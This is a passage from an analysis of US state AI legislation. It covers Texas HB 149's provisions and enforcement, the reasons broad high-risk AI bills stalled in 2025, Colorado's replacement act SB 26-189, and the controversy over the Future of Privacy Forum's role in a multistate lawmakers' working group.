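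Texas focused its discrimination ban on intent, as Polis had urged Colorado's lawmakers to do. Under the act, disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the hiring software in Austin marked down older applicants because of a pattern in its training data, the company would not violate HB 149 unless someone had intended that result. The act also does not require the company to test the software or tell applicants about it. Existing civil rights law still applies, and the ban covers only conduct that is already unlawful, so it mainly adds new penalties and a role for the attorney general. Insurers subject to their own discrimination rules are exempt, and federally insured banks comply if they follow banking law.

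The act also amended Texas's biometric privacy law. Under the amended law, a photo online doesn't count as consent to capture a person's face geometry unless that person made the photo public. But companies may generally use biometric identifiers to train AI, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

### Rules for government, a sandbox and a council

Government agencies in Texas must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if it is obvious. Agencies may not give people social scores that lead to unjustified or unrelated mistreatment or violate their rights. They may not use AI to identify specific people from biometric data or images gathered online without consent, if gathering the material would infringe those people's rights. The definition of a governmental entity excludes state universities and hospital districts.

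In their 2025 report, Gluck, Rice and their colleagues likened such rules to the "prohibited AI practices" in the European Union's AI Act. They found it notable that Republican-led Texas and Montana adopted these rules for government while critics attacked broad bills for resembling European regulation. They took this as a sign that some restrictions may be more acceptable for the public sector than for private industry.

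The comparison works for social scoring, which the EU also bans. But HB 149 doesn't divide neatly between public and private, because its ban on manipulation also applies to companies and has a European counterpart. The laws differ more on intent, since the EU's ban can apply when a system has the effect of manipulating people harmfully, while Texas requires that someone intended the harm.

Gluck and colleagues classified HB 149 mainly as a sandbox law, a sign of how little of the Colorado model was left. The sandbox program lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months, or longer with good cause, without the state licenses they would normally need. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback. The attorney general and state agencies can't punish them for breaking a rule that the program has waived, but the program can't waive the act's own bans. The sandbox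 is useful to companies testing products in licensed fields such as medicine or finance, but it offers little to employers, who don't need a license to screen applicants.

A new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven members, three appointed by the governor and two each by the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House. It can study the law, train public agencies and recommend changes, but it can't make binding rules. The act also overrides local rules on AI, so a city such as Austin couldn't regulate the use of AI in hiring as New York City does.

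### How Texas enforces the act

The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. He had until September 1, 2026, eight months after the act took effect, to put a complaint form online. The act's investigative powers depend on that form, because it allows him to demand information after receiving a complaint through it. (A separate clause excuses state agencies from new duties for which the legislature has provided no money.)

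Under HB 149, once the Texas attorney general has a complaint about an AI system, he can ask the company for a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. The company may have to reconstruct this information after the complaint, because HB 149 dropped HB 1709's requirement to write much of it down in advance.

The Texas attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation, and cannot sue if it does so and documents the changes. Virginia's bill would have let its attorney general decide whether to allow time for a fix. But the Texas penalties are much higher: $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. State agencies can also suspend or revoke a violator's license if the attorney general recommends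 it.

Some of the act's defenses seem to belong to a different kind of law. The act presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter," but the chapter contains no duty of reasonable care. Gluck and colleagues described this presumption as a benefit for companies that comply with the act, but the enacted wording does not make it conditional on compliance.

They also described a defense for companies that fix a violation and follow a recognized risk framework. The enacted text is again more generous, because it doesn't mention fixing the violation. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback, and it needs to follow a framework only if it relies on its own internal review. This kind of defense makes sense for a duty to prevent accidental discrimination, which a company may well discover by testing, but it is much less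 clear how testing could show a company that it had intended to discriminate.

Abbott signed the act while Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's signed copy, he wrote that he was approving it because it was unclear what federal law would say. He added that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would instruct state agencies to make sure Texas did not lose federal funding.

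## Why did most of these bills stall?

The best count of these bills is FPF's October 2025 report by Justine Gluck, Beth Do and Tatiana Rice. It shows how rarely broad bills passed but doesn't explain why. Governors' worries about business were the most visible reason bills failed, though most failed long before a governor had to act on them.

### What the 2025 numbers mean

Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies build or use AI. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on subjects such as elections and public education. They included rules for government agencies if the rules would probably bind the agencies' suppliers. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which uses much broader criteria, tracked 1,033 AI bills that year.

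They counted 20 of the 210 bills as enacted, or about 9%. They treated a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, so the 20 include nine that still awaited a governor's signature. The 20 exclude laws that deal only with government's own use of AI, although the 210 include such bills. Among the roughly 160 bills that set obligations for industry, the success rate was 12.5%.

High-risk bills made up about 11% of the total. Five advanced "beyond one chamber" and 19 never got past introduction. The phrase apparently means passing at least one chamber, because a supplement by Gluck and colleagues lists exactly five standalone high-risk bills that did so:

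- **California SB 420** would have required impact assessments, a governance program, notices and a chance to appeal.
- **California AB 1018** would have required disclosures, opt-outs, performance evaluations and outside audits.
- **New York S 1169** would have banned high-risk systems that discriminate or have not passed an independent audit.
- **Connecticut SB 2** passed the state senate.
- **Virginia HB 2094** passed both chambers, and Youngkin vetoed it.

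None of the five bills was law when the report came out. Even the count of five makes the Colorado model look more successful than it was, because Connecticut's senators removed the impact assessments from SB 2 before passing it.

No state enacted a new standalone high-risk law in 2025. Connecticut added some similar rules to its existing privacy law through SB 1295, and California and New Jersey were preparing regulations under theirs. More states adopted Colorado's terms than its duties. Utah limited an existing disclosure rule to "high-risk" conversations with generative AI, and Montana required a risk policy for AI that makes consequential decisions in critical infrastructure.

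These counts are weak evidence of causes, partly because most bills fail anyway. If each of the 24 high-risk bills had had the average 9.5% chance of passing, about two would have become law, and the chance that none did would have been roughly one in eleven. This calculation treats the bills as independent, which they were not. There is also rarely a record of why a bill died in committee.

Party may partly explain why most of these bills stalled. Democrats introduced about 75% of the 210 bills, but Republicans sponsored nearly 41% of those that passed. All five high-risk bills that passed a chamber had Democratic sponsors. But party control can't be the whole explanation, because SB 2 failed in Connecticut, where the governor and House speaker were both Democrats.

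### Governors, Europe and critics on both sides

Carrier Management (2026) reported that governors vetoed or derailed the earlier, broader bills because they thought them too onerous for the industry. This explanation has the clearest evidence of any proposed cause, because Lamont publicly explained his veto threats and Youngkin publicly explained his veto. Vetoes and veto threats can't directly explain why the 19 other bills never got past introduction, although some lawmakers may have given up early because they expected a veto.

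The governors also feared costs that they had not measured. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, tried to estimate such costs in more detail in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2025. He listed seven uses of AI in filling a single job, from drafting the job description to setting the salary, and argued that Texas's first bill would require a separate impact assessment for each. He put the possible fines at $350,000 to $1.4 million.

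This probably overstates the burden, because the bill covered only outputs that weighed more than any other factor in a decision. Software that filters applicants would meet that test, but software that drafts a job description or books interviews would be unlikely to. An employer might therefore have faced one or two assessments for each job opening, which is still a real burden.

Ball also thought the Texas bill showed the "Brussels Effect," in which other countries adopt European standards through institutional momentum. He returned to the theme in February in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025), when about a dozen states were considering such bills. The bills did resemble the EU's AI Act, which Rice had named among SB 2's sources. Civil society groups replied that the Colorado and Virginia texts were much narrower than the Act and differed greatly from it in substance despite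 shared definitions.

By early 2025, being labeled European hurt these bills politically. Even Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, publicly agreed with Vice President JD Vance that Europe's model would not work in the United States. The label explains Republican hostility better than it explains the resistance in Connecticut, where Lamont's administration talked mostly about timing, innovation and companies leaving the state.

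The bills also had critics on both sides. *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, a news report excerpted by the free-market R Street Institute, described concerns that detailed assessments would slow down new companies. Consumer groups objected that the exceptions for human review would let one person rubber-stamp a system's output. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called Virginia's bill "full of loopholes" but praised New Mexico's stronger bill, HB 60.

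An exemption that reduced business opposition could therefore cost sponsors the support of consumer advocates. Virginia's bill passed its senate by only two votes, far short of the margin needed to override a veto. But neither side was united. Workday, a human resources software company that is being sued over alleged discrimination involving its hiring tool, endorsed the multistate working group's efforts. In Colorado, a coalition of labor, consumer and civil rights groups kept defending the 2024 act. Opposition from consumer groups probably made these bills easier to defeat, but there is little evidence that it alone defeated any of them.

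### Pressure from Washington

In May 2025 the House Commerce Committee approved language that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Republicans had put it in a budget bill. According to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025), the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that it might break the Senate's Byrd Rule, which limits such bills to spending and revenue. The multistate working group also opposed the ban. Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) reported that Senator Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, a member of the group's steering committee, sought help from Republicans who had signed its open letter in December 2024.

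The proposal had collapsed by mid-July (Grande, 2025, *Top Data Privacy & AI Developments Of 2025*). Republicans tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

The best-known failures came too early to be explained by the prospect of Congress overriding state laws, though that prospect could reasonably lead a cautious governor to wait. Lamont first threatened a veto in 2024, and Capriglione replaced his Texas bill and Youngkin issued his veto in March 2025, two months before the committee's vote. The executive order didn't stop the states either. Fortune (2026) reported that six months later they were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled, though mostly with narrower laws on matters such as children's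 use of chatbots.

A federal override remains a threat. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws and would place a duty of care on AI companies. Colorado and Texas had already dropped their own versions of that duty.

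### Colorado's second thoughts

Colorado's act was due to take effect in February 2026. Governor Polis had signed it with reservations, and efforts to amend it began almost at once. He called a special session in August 2025, but lawmakers could agree only to delay the act until June 30, 2026.

Polis then convened a working group, which published proposed revisions. A few weeks later Rodriguez, the sponsor of the original act, introduced a bill containing most of them, according to a comparison the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) prepared for its members. Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the 2024 act in federal court. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reported that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

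The new bill, SB 26-189, passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to Clark Hill's *Long Saga of Colorado AI Act Appears to Have Come to Close* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old act would have taken effect. (FPF gives the date as May 15.)

Colorado's governor signed the first such law and then asked for changes to it, which may have discouraged other states. But Colorado delayed the law only after the bills in Virginia, Texas and Connecticut had failed or been scaled back. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its account of Colorado's revision, suggests that the influence partly ran the other way, because other states' failure to pass similar laws left Colorado an outlier. Most likely, each state's hesitation made it easier for the next state to justify its own.

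FPF also cites complaints about costs for small businesses and a general turn against regulation in 2025. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites federal pressure and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act as further reasons. The EU delay can't have had much effect, because EU bodies agreed on it only in May 2026, after Polis's working group had finished its proposals.

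SB 26-189 keeps most of the disclosure rules and drops the duties to prevent discrimination:

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Deployers, with an exemption for some small ones | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's information for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, bias testing | Uses, data, limitations, instructions |
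| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system and nature of the decision | Use of the technology and how to learn more |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction, appeal | System's role, correction, human review |
| Small deployers | Lighter duties | Same duties as others |
| Right to cure | None | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |

The Denver company's software from the earlier example would still fall under the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision, including by scoring or ranking people. It also explicitly counts job applicants as consumers, which the Virginia and Texas bills had left unclear.

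The company could give its advance notice through a prominent link near the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to explain in plain language what part the software played. It would also have to tell her how to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

She could correct false data but not the score itself, and she could ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply default to the software's output. This is a higher standard than the 2024 act set, but the company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." With 1,900 unread applications, the Denver company would surely argue that it can't afford many such reviews.

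FPF reads the new law as covering hiring but no other employment decisions. The text is less clear, because it counts employees as consumers and mentions decisions about compensation. FPF also says both laws cover the same fields, but the new law's list leaves out legal services.

The new law relies entirely on existing civil rights law to prevent discrimination. In a discrimination case, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own conduct to the other. Developers are liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to. Complying with the new law is no defense. A rejected applicant will find it easier to learn which tool scored her, but the employer no longer has to check whether that tool is fair.

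Enforcement of Colorado's new law looks thin, because only the attorney general can enforce it and lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. He must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

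### The dispute over FPF

Critics of the state bills began criticizing FPF in January 2025. Ball wrote in his newsletter that the Texas bill had come out of FPF's working group, and he called FPF a progressive nonprofit focused on "importing EU-style technology law."

On January 24 an opinion article in the online magazine UnHerd also criticized FPF for receiving $1.7 million in federal grants under President Biden, more than half of it from the State Department and the rest from the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. According to the article, members of the working group had introduced more than ten almost identical bills, and FPF had just deleted phrases about promoting equity and advancing Biden's AI order from its website. The same day, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's part in promoting the bills. Polonetsky replied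 that FPF was a "neutral facilitator."

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) left the working group on February 25. In an FPF statement, Polonetsky said he did not want misperceptions about the group to damage FPF's wider reputation for being nonpartisan. He denied that FPF had played any role in the Texas bill or taken a position on it, and said Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group. He said the federal grants paid for work on data flows and privacy technology, and that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for its work on state legislation.

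Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on April 7. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), he demanded the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the group, a list of its AI meetings since January 2024, and a list of web pages it had changed since the November 2024 election. He cited Rice's February 2024 comments to Connecticut lawmakers on SB 2 and a talk in which she discussed state AI laws.

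Cruz's best-documented charge was that FPF had changed its public account of its past. He linked to an archived press release in which FPF presented two of the grants as advancing Biden's executive order, and to a later version with a new title that left the order out. Polonetsky's February statement had not addressed the similar complaint in UnHerd.

Cruz had much less evidence about the Texas bill. In his Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he called FPF "a key player" in the bill's creation. The letter lists the bill only in a footnote, among those "developed with FPF's assistance," and gives no evidence that FPF staff helped write it.

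The link to the working group is much stronger. Capriglione worked closely with the group, and his first proposal followed many key features of SB 2, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0*. Lawmakers in the group said in their December 2024 open letter, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that they planned to release draft model bills by early January. The release would not imply that every member endorsed the drafts. So ideas from Connecticut probably reached Texas through a network that FPF had organized. That is compatible with FPF's denial, because lawmakers in the network could copy one another without FPF's help.

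Similar wording in different states doesn't prove that FPF wrote the bills either. Companies and advocacy groups also circulate model texts, and the ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compared state bills with two such texts, including one from Workday.

Rice's support for SB 2 is harder to reconcile with FPF's description of itself as neutral. Several lawmakers had asked FPF in 2023 to be an "independent, nonpartisan facilitator," according to Tech Policy Press. Favoring a bill is compatible with being nonpartisan, but not with being neutral about that bill.

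In the spring of 2024, Rice publicly backed SB 2 while she was the working group's contact for outside speakers. The bill's author chaired the group's steering committee. A lawmaker who disliked SB 2 would have had good reason to doubt that FPF was neutral about it. Polonetsky's denial covered only the Texas bill, and he could hardly have made the same denial about Connecticut's.

Rice supported the bill under her own name, and there is no sign that she or FPF kept the bill's critics out of the working group. In January 2025 the group invited EPIC to discuss the Connecticut and Texas bills, and EPIC's speaker urged lawmakers to close loopholes and let individuals sue (EPIC, 2025). FPF seems to have run the bipartisan group fairly, but it was not neutral on SB 2.
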